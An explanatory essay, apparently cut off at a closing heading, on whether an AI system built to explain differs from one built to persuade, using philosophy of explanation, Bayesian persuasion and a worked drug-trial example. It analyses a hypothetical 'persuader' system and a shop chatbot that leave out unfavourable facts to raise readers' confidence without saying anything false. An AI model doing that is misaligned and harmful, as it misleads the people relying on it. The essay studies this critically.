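# Optimizing for Belief Change versus Optimizing for Understanding in AI Explanation

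## What explaining, persuading, believing and understanding mean

To explain something is to help a person see how or why it is so. To persuade someone is to bring that person round to a view. People do both with words, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do both as well. The two activities can produce the same text. Here is an example:

> The Earth's axis leans at about 23 degrees and points the same way all year. In June the northern half of the planet leans toward the Sun, so sunlight falls on it more steeply and for more hours a day. In December it leans away, which is why Canada has winter while Australia has summer. Distance from the Sun cannot be the cause, because the Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January, during the Canadian winter.

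A teacher might have written this so that pupils could work out what a year would be like on a planet with an upright axis. An advocate might have written it to persuade someone who thinks summer comes when the Earth gets near the Sun. The advocate would be satisfied once that person gave up the idea, even if they couldn't work out anything about the upright planet. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which of the two wrote it.

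Explaining and persuading may differ in the writer's aim rather than in the words. This may not matter much with human writers, since few people write with only one aim. But a developer can train a language model either to change readers' beliefs or to help them understand, and so needs to know whether these are really different results.

### Argument and explanation

Arguments and explanations both give reasons in answer to the question "why?", but the question has two senses, which the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). In the first, the speaker assumes that something is so and asks what made it so. In the second, the speaker asks what grounds there are for believing it. For example, someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks why wants evidence, because the hurricane has not veered yet and there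 is nothing to explain.

*Argument and Explanation* (Hahn and Tešić, 2023) illustrates the difference between arguing and explaining with a piece of cheese. Suppose you find nibbled cheese in your kitchen. A mouse would explain it, but the mouse is not an argument that the cheese was nibbled, because you can already see that it was. The nibbled cheese is an argument that there is a mouse, which you have not seen. The two facts are related in the same way in both cases, and the difference is which one is in doubt. The same applies to the text about the seasons. For a Canadian who has never doubted that January is cold, the Earth's tilt explains the cold. For someone who doubts the tilt, the opposite seasons of Canada and Australia are an argument for it.

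On Hempel's own account of explanation the two come together. An explanation, on this account, consists of statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, from which a description E of the event follows by logic:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then climbs fast. The premises of the explanation are conditions and laws. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand with heat, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside, so the mercury drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the level rises. Hempel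 and Oppenheim require that the premises be true and testable by observation, that the statement of what happened follow logically from them, and that the derivation need the laws.

An explanation of this kind is an argument. In Hempel's view, it gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, so any adequate answer to "why is it so?" could also answer "why believe it?" Hempel and Oppenheim drew a similar conclusion about prediction, which on their account has the same form as explanation and differs only in whether the event is already known. The same words about the thermometer can explain the dip to someone who has just watched the mercury fall and give someone who is about to put the thermometer in the water a reason to expect it. This supports the idea that the difference lies outside the text, although Hempel and Oppenheim place it in what people already know, not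 in what the writer is trying to do.

However, the model also counts some arguments as explanations when they explain nothing. The standard counterexample, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the Sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. The same formula can be rearranged to derive the height from the shadow, h = s × tan θ. This is a good argument that the pole has that height, but it doesn't explain why. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's diagnosis was that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Salmon also pointed out that irrelevant premises do no harm to an argument but ruin an explanation. For example, a man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant,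 but the pills are not the reason. The content of a text can therefore show that a sound argument fails as an explanation, whatever its author intended.

Even where the two notions are distinct, their effects overlap. Hahn and Tešić review experiments in which explanations made people more confident that a claim was true, that a future event they had to explain would happen, or that a past event they were unsure about had happened. They also cite findings that people fall back on explanations to support a claim when they have little evidence for it. A writer who wants only to explain will therefore often change what readers believe, so a change in belief is, by itself, poor evidence that anyone intended it.

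### Persuasion, by reasons and otherwise

Most writers take persuasion to include trying to change what someone believes. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) uses a common definition of persuasion as a successful, deliberate attempt to influence someone's state of mind through communication, where that person keeps some freedom to resist. McKenna adds that persuasion has a direction, because the persuader wants the other person's attitude to move a particular way and fails if it moves the other way.

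*Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines persuasion without requiring intention. One person persuades another of a claim whenever the second comes to believe it because of what the first said. The teacher who wrote about the seasons therefore persuades every pupil who comes to believe, because of the explanation, that the Earth's tilt causes them, whatever the teacher intended. This definition is useful for counting effects, but it doesn't distinguish the teacher from the advocate, since both count as persuading. Direction does distinguish them, and it can be applied to a language model without first deciding whether the model intends anything. The test is whether some process selected the system's outputs because they move readers toward a particular claim.

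Some persuasion works through reasons. McKenna uses a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if (1) A brings about the change, (2) A does so only by giving B reasons for the attitude, (3) B changes because of those reasons, and (4) A intends all of this. The third condition rules out accidents. If A's arguments for higher taxes don't convince B but prompt B to read about the subject and find better arguments, A has not rationally persuaded B. Other persuasion works by stirring emotions or by reminding people which group they belong to. Coercion, indoctrination and manipulation are not forms of persuasion, and on McKenna's account they bypass a person's freedom. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes and criticizes a cruder scheme that bioethicists often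 use, in which persuasion means influence by reasons, coercion means force that leaves no choice, and manipulation covers everything in between.

Giving reasons is hard to separate from other kinds of influence. McKenna imagines a film of a factory farm with almost no commentary. The film states no reasons, yet a viewer who comes to think the farm is wrong has responded to good ones. The opposite case, which matters more here, is a historian who writes in a sober, factual style and states nothing false, but chooses only the facts that flatter a favourite king. McKenna calls this manipulative, even though the historian may count as giving reasons. Checking each sentence for truth would not detect the manipulation. Assuming that persuaders are always one-sided would not solve the problem either, because an advocate with a strong case, such as the case for the tilt of the Earth, can persuade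 while presenting all the evidence, in a text that may be as fair as any teacher's.

### Belief, understanding and acceptance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Belief comes in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true), as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief. Bets are one way to measure it. If you think a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut, your confidence is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is open. An advocate for the tilt is trying to raise other people's confidence in it.

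Understanding is harder to put on a scale. You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand the rain, you would have to connect it with other things, and most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) treat grasping such connections as central. The philosopher of education Harvey Siegel offers a rough test of whether a student understands a scientific theory in *Should Teachers Aim to Get Their Students to Believe Things?* (2017). A student who understands a theory can define its main concepts, explain how they relate, show how the theory applies to concrete cases, apply it to new cases, and appreciate at least some of the evidence for it.

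Understanding something is different from feeling that one understands it. Hempel warned that a bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, and the philosopher Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

Understanding can come without belief. One of Siegel's examples is Ptolemaic astronomy, the ancient system that put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet move round a small circle whose centre moves round a larger one. A student of the history of science can learn to use these circles to explain why Mars sometimes seems to drift backwards across the sky, and can say what would happen if the small circle were larger. The student passes most of Siegel's test and believes that, according to Ptolemy, Mars circles the Earth, but does not believe that Mars actually does so.

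The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Understanding without Justification or Belief*, holds that understanding something requires grasping what is at least approximately true about it. By that standard, the student understands Ptolemy's theory, but that isn't enough to understand Mars. This distinction is easy to lose when testing readers on a text, because a reader can score full marks on what an account says and how it fits together even if the account is false.

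Belief without understanding is more familiar. Many adults would confidently say that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, because someone told them so at school, but couldn't say what would happen on a planet with an upright axis. Dellsén gives the example of a person who justifiably believes all the relevant historical facts about the Comanche people but cannot see how those facts together explain why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Such a person needs no further facts, and an advocate who wanted them to believe those facts would have nothing left to do.

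Acceptance is a third attitude, besides belief and disbelief. Dellsén takes the distinction between belief and acceptance from the philosopher L. J. Cohen. For Cohen, people believe a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when the matter comes up, and accept it if they adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do in some context. A defence lawyer can accept in court that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. Someone can also believe a claim without accepting it, for example by believing that a ladder is safe but refusing to treat that as settled before checking it.

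Dellsén uses acceptance to argue that even understanding the world does not require belief. In the example, Carrie is a leading string theorist in a world where string theory happens to be true. Carrie explains physical phenomena with the theory as well as anyone alive, but doubts its methods and does not feel that it is true. Dellsén thinks Carrie clearly understands the basic structure of that world. Park (2018), in *Understanding without Justification and Belief?*, replies that separating understanding from belief has drawbacks, one of which is that we could no longer infer any claim about the world from what we understand. That is a serious objection in Carrie's case, because people study physics to find out what the world is like. It is a much weaker objection in the case of the student of Ptolemy, because nobody wants to infer anything about Mars from that student's understanding. So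 a reader can understand an account without believing it, even if Park is right about understanding the world.

### Where a language model can have an objective

A teacher has an aim in mind. For a language model, it is safer to speak of an objective, meaning whatever its outputs are selected for. That selection happens in several places.

The earliest stage is training on text. A language model, as Hahn and Tešić describe it, estimates how probable different sequences of words are. Developers train it by showing it an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The objective at this stage is prediction, and the score doesn't measure what any reader believes or understands. If the passage about the seasons is in the training data, the model gets the same credit for predicting its next word whether a teacher or an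 advocate wrote it, and it learns to continue both kinds of writing.

Developers then usually train the model further with rewards. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a person, an automatic check, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict scores. A developer could reward an explanation for how much it raises readers' confidence in a claim, for how close it brings their confidence to what the evidence supports, or for how well they then do on new problems. A developer could also reward it for how much people like it, which is different from the other three.

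Selection can also happen after training. A system might have the model write sixteen drafts, score each with a reward model, and send the reader only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model, and a system without the filter could have produced any of the sixteen drafts. The objective here is in the rule for choosing a draft, although two systems with opposite rules may pick the same one.

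Finally, instructions also set a model's objective. The company that builds a product on a model usually gives it standing instructions that users do not see, and users add their own. "Convince the reader that the tilt causes the seasons" and "make sure the reader could work out the seasons on another planet" give the same model different objectives. How closely the model follows either instruction depends on its earlier training.

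These objectives can conflict. Suppose a shop that sells heat pumps runs a chatbot on a model whose developer rewarded it for answers that people rated highly. The shop instructs the chatbot to persuade customers to buy. A customer who wants to understand heat pumps asks how one works. Most of the answer involves no conflict, since a clear account of how the pump moves heat from the outside air into the house helps both the shop and the customer and will probably be rated highly too. The objectives do conflict over whether to mention that the pump delivers less heat as the weather gets colder. The customer needs that fact to work out what would happen in a hard winter, but the shop may prefer that the chatbot leave it out, which it could do without saying anything false.

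## Three objectives for a system that explains, with a worked example

In the heat pump example, the shop and the customer have different interests in one sentence about cold weather. The chatbot's exact objective determines whether that difference changes what it writes. A developer has to define this objective as something a computer can score.

Suppose a system has some evidence about a claim and has to choose a message to send. Write m for the message and p(m) for the probability the reader gives the claim after reading it. Let w be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let E stand for an expected, or average, value. A system with a target-belief objective selects the message that makes the reader most confident in the claim:

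maximize p(m)

A system with an accuracy objective selects the message that leaves the reader with the smallest expected error, given the evidence:

minimize E[(w − p(m))² | evidence]

A system with an understanding objective selects the message after which the reader does best on a test. The n questions ask how the thing works, what will happen in new cases and what would happen if things were different (counterfactuals), and sᵢ is the reader's mark on question i:

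maximize E[(s₁ + … + sₙ) / n]

The target-belief formula omits w, the truth of the claim, so a system can do well on it by making people believe something false. A system can also do well on the understanding formula without convincing anybody, because that formula omits p(m), the reader's confidence.

The squared error in the accuracy formula is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really hold, and strictly proper if any other answer has a worse expected score. They treat scores as rewards to maximize. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as losses to minimize, as the formula above does.

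Some algebra shows why squared error is strictly proper. If the evidence supports a probability q and the reader ends up at p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

No message can change q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty left in the evidence. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when the reader's confidence matches the evidence.

Other measures of error that look just as sensible lack this property. Take the distance between p and the truth, without squaring it. If the evidence supports 0.8, the expected distance is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, or 0.8 − 0.6p, which falls as p rises and is smallest at p = 1, when the reader is completely certain. A developer who chose this score to reward accuracy would reward the system for making every reader certain of whichever answer is more likely.

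### Four trials of a drug

A company has run four trials of a drug, which either works or doesn't. Before hearing about them, the reader thinks the chances are even. A drug that works gives a positive result in two thirds of trials, while a drug that doesn't work gives a positive result in one third. Each positive result therefore doubles the odds that the drug works, and each negative result halves them. Odds of 4 to 1, for example, are a probability of 4/5, or 0.80.

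Suppose two systems know all four trial results. Both can omit trials but can't misreport them. The "persuader" has a target-belief objective, and the target belief is that the drug works. The "reporter" has an accuracy objective. For now, the reader believes each message and assumes it mentions every trial.

If all four trials were positive, both systems report all four. The odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, and the reader's probability reaches 0.94. The two systems can send the same text, with the same effect.

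If three were positive, the persuader leaves out the failure. The reader sees odds of 8 to 1 and reaches a probability of 0.89, but the full evidence supports 0.80. If one was positive, the persuader mentions only that one, and the reader reaches 0.67, but the full evidence supports 0.20.

| Positive results out of four | Reader's confidence, reporter | Reader's confidence, persuader | Expected squared error, reporter | Expected squared error, persuader |
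|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The gap is small when the evidence favours the drug and large when it doesn't. Weighting the rows by how often each result would occur gives an expected squared error of 0.27 for the persuader's readers and 0.16 for the reporter's. Readers who get no message stay at 0.50 and have an error of 0.25, so the persuader leaves people slightly worse off than silence would, even though everything it tells them is true.

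The reporter doesn't have to list every trial either. With three successes and one failure, a message that mentions only two of the successes also leaves the reader at 0.80, because the other success and the failure cancel out. Both systems can leave trials out, but the persuader's omissions move the reader away from what the evidence supports.

### Readers who know what the system is after

A reader who knows that the company ran four trials and that the persuader hides failures can infer the missing results, so the persuader gains nothing by hiding them. Three reported successes give odds of 8 to 1, and the silence about the fourth trial halves them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. One reported success and three silences give odds of 2 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20.

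The reader has to know that a trial is missing and why. If the fourth trial is still running, 0.89 is the right answer after three successes, and a suspicious reader who counts the missing trial as a failure ends up with an estimate that is too low.

Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, the buyer assumes the worst about it, and the salesman does best by disclosing everything. A salesman with excellent data will show it, so buyers take silence to mean the data is less than excellent. That gives a salesman with good data a reason to show it too, and the same reasoning applies to successively weaker data.

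But an explanation is nearly always shorter than the evidence behind it. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom leaves open what happens when the buyer doesn't know how much data exists, as most people don't when they ask a chatbot about a drug.

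Real readers are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In the disclosure experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) measured people's suspicion more directly, with a game about five hidden sticks. A judge decides whether the sticks are longer than 5 inches on average. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Each contestant can show the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, and then acted as the judge.

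Of these participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick, and weak evidence backfired with them. A 6-inch stick is slightly longer than the midpoint, but if it is the best the "longer" contestant can find, the other four must be 6 inches or less. After a weak stick, these participants' confidence in that contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 didn't expect the strongest stick, and the same weak evidence left them at 50. Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they were thinking. Still, a third of the participants knew the contestants' incentives and didn't treat a weak stick as evidence against the contestant's side.

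### Persuading a reader who knows everything about the sender

A writer can persuade a fully informed, perfectly rational reader without having good evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses what information will come to light and a receiver who knows exactly how and why the sender chose it. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

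Their example is a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The prosecutor can't hide results but can choose what kind of investigation to run. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts the 30 who are guilty.

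The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions. The judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if everyone had been acquitted without an investigation.

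The company with the drug can do something similar. Suppose a doctor will prescribe the drug if she is at least two-thirds confident in it. If the company publishes all the results, she prescribes only after three or four successes, which happens 35 percent of the time. If the company instead commits to announcing only "pass" or "fail", with at least two successes out of four counting as a pass, a doctor who knows this rule will be 69 percent confident after hearing "pass". She will then prescribe the drug whenever it passes, which happens 65 percent of the time.

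Bayes' rule requires informed readers' confidence, averaged over all the messages they might receive, to equal the confidence they started with. The doctor's average therefore stays at 0.50 under either policy, while the persuader's trusting readers end up at an average of 0.77. A system whose reward is the reader's probability can't gain on average from readers who know its policy. It can gain if the reward jumps at some threshold, such as the probability at which a judge convicts or a doctor prescribes.

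For a system with an accuracy objective, telling informed readers everything is always at least as good as any other policy. This follows from two results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief, meaning that its graph curves upward. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a proper scoring rule, written as a reward, always has a convex expected score.

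The prosecutor's trick depends on the sender being bound to report whatever the investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, including drug trials, which researchers must register before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who isn't bound can sometimes do equally well by repeating an experiment and disclosing only a favourable result. Cheng and You (2025) apply the theory to language models in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using the sender's payoff as a training reward.

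### Formal models of teachers and advocates

Cognitive scientists have written down what a good teacher does in much the same way. In the model that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) present in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, a teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and chooses examples d to help a learner infer it:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit h. The learner knows that the teacher is trying to help and therefore infers more from the examples.

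Shafto and colleagues tested this with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner guesses where the rectangle is. The model predicts that a teacher who marks two inside points will put them in opposite corners, because the learner can then draw the smallest rectangle that contains both. People who played the teacher put their inside points in the corners at a rate of 87 percent per unit of area, and put nearly all their outside points just beyond the edge. Learners guessed rectangles with the points in the corners when they thought a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

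This teacher maximizes the learner's belief in a hypothesis, which is also what a persuader does. Barnett and colleagues bring out the similarity by defining an informative speaker and a persuasive one side by side. Here u is what the speaker says, w is the true state of the world, and w* is the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in:

informative speaker: maximize ln P(w | u)

persuasive speaker: maximize ln P(w* | u)

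The formulas differ only by an asterisk. If the target happens to be true, they are identical, and so are the best things to say. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that explaining and persuading can have different objectives but use the same words.

It also shows that a teacher of this kind doesn't have an accuracy objective as defined above. Suppose a teacher knows from another source that the drug works, and the learner will take the trials at face value. With three successes and one failure, the teacher brings the learner closest to the truth by leaving out the failure, just as the persuader would. The learner becomes more confident in something true, but more confident than the four trials justify. Whether that is good teaching depends on whether the learner is supposed to get the right answer or to judge the evidence.

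Most real speakers want to inform and persuade at once. Barnett and colleagues model them by adding the two formulas, with a weight β on persuasion. We can do the same with squared error by setting the reward to 0.2 times the reader's confidence, minus the expected squared error. Suppose that only one of the four trials was positive. The best message then reports the success and two of the three failures, which leaves the trusting reader with a confidence of 0.33. This system looks far more honest than the pure persuader, whose reader reaches 0.67, but it still omits one of the failures.

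### A fact that only the understanding objective rewards

Suppose the drug does nothing until a liver enzyme converts it into an active form, so it fails in patients who lack the enzyme. Suppose also that the trials enrolled an ordinary mix of patients, so learning about the enzyme doesn't change the odds that the drug works for patients in general. A reader who has seen all four results, three successes and one failure, stays at 0.80 after hearing about the enzyme. Neither the persuader nor the reporter gets any reward for mentioning it.

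An understanding objective does reward it, because a reader needs it to answer questions such as these:

- Why does the drug do nothing in some patients?
- What will happen to a patient who also takes a medicine that blocks the enzyme?
- If the company sold the drug in its active form, would it help patients who lack the enzyme?

The table compares four readers, assuming that nobody can guess the answers.

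| What the reader has learned | Confidence that the drug works | Expected squared error | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three successes only | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0 of 3 |
| All four results | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 of 3 |
| All four results and the role of the enzyme | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but thinks the company faked the trials | 0.10 | 0.65 | 3 of 3 |

The reader in the last row gets full marks without believing the theory. This reader can say that, according to the company's account, a patient taking the enzyme blocker will get no benefit, much as a student of Ptolemy can say where the system puts Mars. But if a question asks whether a patient with the enzyme will actually get better on the drug, the sceptic answers no and loses the mark, so the test partly measures whether the reader is convinced. A developer who wants to measure understanding separately from belief therefore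 has to ask what follows from the account.

One objection is that the accuracy objective ignores the enzyme only because it scores a single claim. A developer could also score the reader's confidence that the drug will work in a patient who lacks the enzyme. Someone who has seen only the trial results might put that at 0.80, when the right answer is close to 0, so the reporter would have a good reason to mention the enzyme. With enough claims of this kind, a system trained for accuracy would have to explain nearly everything that a system trained for understanding would. The objection is right about readers who trust what they read, but the two objectives still score the sceptic differently, as a success under one and a bad failure under the other.

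Explanations tend to raise confidence, so a persuader might mention the enzyme too. Mentioning it therefore doesn't prove that the system's objective was understanding.

### Telling the objectives apart by behaviour

A single message may give no evidence of the system's objective, as with the four successful trials. But systems with different objectives should behave differently when someone changes the evidence, the questions or the reader.

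The simplest test is to reverse the facts. If the results change from three successes to one, belief falls from 0.80 to 0.20 for the reporter's reader and from 0.89 to 0.67 for the persuader's reader. The persuader's reader never drops below 0.50, because the persuader can always say nothing. A tester can also keep the facts fixed and reverse the target. In the stick game, participants considered sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. A contestant's best choice is the 9-inch stick if the judge is meant to say "longer" and the 2-inch stick if the judge is meant to say "shorter". For a system with an understanding objective, the tester reverses the mechanism. If the enzyme destroys the drug instead of activating it, the system's explanation should now lead readers to expect a stronger effect in patients who lack the enzyme.

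A tester can learn from a system's omissions by giving readers the omitted facts and measuring whether their confidence rises or falls. For the persuader's readers, it always falls or stays the same, with drops from 0.89 to 0.80 or from 0.67 to 0.20. For the reporter's readers, it doesn't change. A system with an understanding objective might also leave out the failed trial, because none of its test questions are about trials, but then it has no reason to include the successful ones.

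This test works only if readers don't know how many trials there were. If they do know, Milgrom's result applies and the persuader may disclose everything, so its behaviour looks the same as the reporter's. Barnett and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sophisticated persuader might hold back its strongest evidence to seem neutral.

Testers can also ask readers about things other than the target claim. Suppose one of four trials was positive, and testers ask how likely a fifth is to succeed. The evidence supports a 40 percent chance, but the persuader's readers, at 0.67 confidence, will answer 56 percent. The reporter's readers will answer correctly but still not know what happens to a patient on the enzyme blocker. Readers taught for understanding will know what happens to that patient, but may not know how many trials failed unless the test covered that too.

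Finally, a tester can watch when the system stops. Suppose two trials succeeded and two failed, and a persuader's reward depends on getting the reader to at least 0.75. Once it has reported the two successes, the reader is at 0.80 and the persuader can stop, while the reporter still has to bring the reader down to 0.50. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor likewise makes the judge only just confident enough to convict. However, a persuader that gets more reward for every increase in confidence won't stop there if it has more successes to report, so continuing doesn't rule out a target-belief objective.

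A system with an understanding objective ignores the threshold. If a reader says after two sentences that the drug obviously works, the system still has to explain the enzyme. It can stop while the reader still thinks the company faked its trials, if the reader can answer the three questions.

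## Is the objective the right way to draw the line?

A tester who changes the evidence or the reader can often work out which objective a system has. That doesn't yet show that the objective is what separates explaining from persuading. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Systems with different objectives can produce the same text.
2. A system's objective fixes what it would have written if the facts or the reader had been different.
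3. Whether the system is explaining or persuading depends on what it would have written in those other cases.

It follows that explaining and persuading differ in their objective, even when the words are the same.

One example is enough to establish Premise 1. When all four drug trials succeed, the persuader and the reporter send the same message.

Premise 2 nearly follows from the definition of an objective, but what a system writes also depends on what it knows and how capable it is. A reporter with bad data will mislead people. Two systems with different objectives can also behave alike for a long time. For example, a persuader facing Milgrom's suspicious buyers discloses everything, as a reporter would, and the two behave differently only if the buyers become more trusting.

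Premise 3 is the one people can reasonably reject. It is a claim about what two ordinary words mean, and the difference between them might instead lie in what the text contains, how the writer delivers it or what happens to the reader.

### Teaching and indoctrination

Since the 1960s, philosophers of education have debated the same candidates for distinguishing indoctrination from teaching: the content of the lesson, the method, the teacher's intention and the outcome for the pupil. The question is fairly new. Lang (2007) recounts in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* that a 1901 dictionary defined indoctrination as "instruction, formal teaching", and that the word became an accusation when John Dewey and other progressive educators attacked authoritarian schooling. Indoctrination is worse than persuasion, but distinguishing it from teaching is a problem with the same structure,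 because an indoctrinator and a good teacher can give the same lesson.

John Wilson proposed in 1964 that indoctrinators teach uncertain beliefs as if they were certain. He called a belief uncertain if a sane and sensible person could know the relevant facts and arguments and still not hold it. Political and religious beliefs are uncertain by this test, but the multiplication table isn't. *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983) reviews the replies. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare asked who decides which people are sane and sensible. He also thought that adults could teach moral rules to small children as certain without indoctrinating them. The philosopher Thomas Green held that a teacher can indoctrinate pupils even with the truth, although they won't know that it is true.

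Other philosophers tried to identify indoctrination by its method, such as drilling pupils or hiding alternatives from them. But teachers drill pupils in French grammar, and nobody calls that indoctrination. Indoctrinators can also use arguments. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli describes students whose teachers tell them that God exists and give them arguments for it, along with rebuttals to the usual challenges. The students can defend the belief in a debate, yet most of us would still say their teachers had indoctrinated them. These failures support premise 3, since neither the content of a lesson nor its delivery distinguishes teaching from indoctrination.

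In the best-known definition by intention, Ivan Snook says that a person indoctrinates pupils with a proposition P if and only if the person teaches with the intention that they "believe P regardless of the evidence". This definition closely resembles the target-belief objective, whose formula leaves out whether the claim is true. A definition by intention also deals with Hare's example, because parents who teach a child not to steal usually hope the child will later think about why.

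Casement argues that teachers can indoctrinate without intending to. In one example, a teacher plays devil's advocate by arguing that killers should be killed, expecting the students to object, but some of them believe it. Another teacher presents three views about stealing and tries to stay neutral, but students notice which one the teacher favours and adopt it out of awe. A history teacher leads a discussion of the morality of slavery, and the students come away thinking that white southerners are bigots. Casement ultimately judges teaching by its effect on the learner. It is indoctrination if it leads the learner to accept, uncritically and as certain, a belief that is false or open to question.

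Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, argues that Snook's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for indoctrination. A teacher may try to indoctrinate students so clumsily that they see through it, so the intention isn't sufficient. It also isn't necessary, because some teachers believe a thing so strongly that they expect any possible evidence to support it. These teachers sincerely offer reasons, but they also choose and frame everything their students see, and the students end up closed to contrary evidence.

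Outcomes don't settle the matter either. Lecture slides from the University of Florida (2023) describe a teacher who tells a class that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, answers questions and considers other hypotheses. A student called Fred ignores the evidence and believes it dogmatically because it's a cool idea. It would be odd to say that the teacher indoctrinated Fred. J. P. White, who defended the intention criterion, complained more generally that if teachers can indoctrinate by accident, almost anything they do might count. Casement replies that indoctrination can be intentional or unintentional, but this doesn't resolve Fred's case. Burtt has a better version of the outcome test, based on whether a teacher's actions, over a long relationship, tend to give students the habit of believing things without evidence, and Fred's teacher passes that test.

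Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate an attempt from its result. Casement's three teachers were trying to teach, but some of their students ended up in the same state as victims of deliberate indoctrination. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, points out that teaching that stops people thinking for themselves is bad even if nobody intended it. We can infer from a system's objective what its outputs are for, but not how they affected a particular reader. A system whose objective is understanding may still leave some readers convinced but with no better understanding. Premise 3 therefore holds only when "explaining" and "persuading" refer to activities rather than results.

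Burtt's sincere believer raises a different difficulty. This teacher means to follow the evidence but picks material because it supports one view, and would have taught the same conclusion whatever the evidence was. By Snook's definition, the teacher isn't indoctrinating anyone. But if an objective is what a process of selection favours, the lessons have a target-belief objective, even though the teacher would deny it. That verdict seems right, which is a reason to draw the line by selection rather than intention, for people as well as models.

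Selection is also easier to check in a model than in a person. Peterson (2008), in *Indoctrination in education*, defends an intentional definition, and has objected elsewhere that nobody can be sure a teacher caused the students' state of mind. Burtt answers that we are just as unsure about teachers' intentions. With a model, unlike a teacher, a developer can read the reward and instructions, and can run the model again on different evidence with a reader who has forgotten nothing and suspects nothing.

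In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral criterion separates education from indoctrination. Children learn to reason partly by absorbing things they can't yet evaluate, such as a language and their family's habits, and someone still has to choose the syllabus. A developer who trains a model for understanding likewise has to write the test, and so decides what readers ought to understand. A test with ten questions about how a drug works and none about how often it fails would reward one-sided explanations that are close to advertising.

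### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

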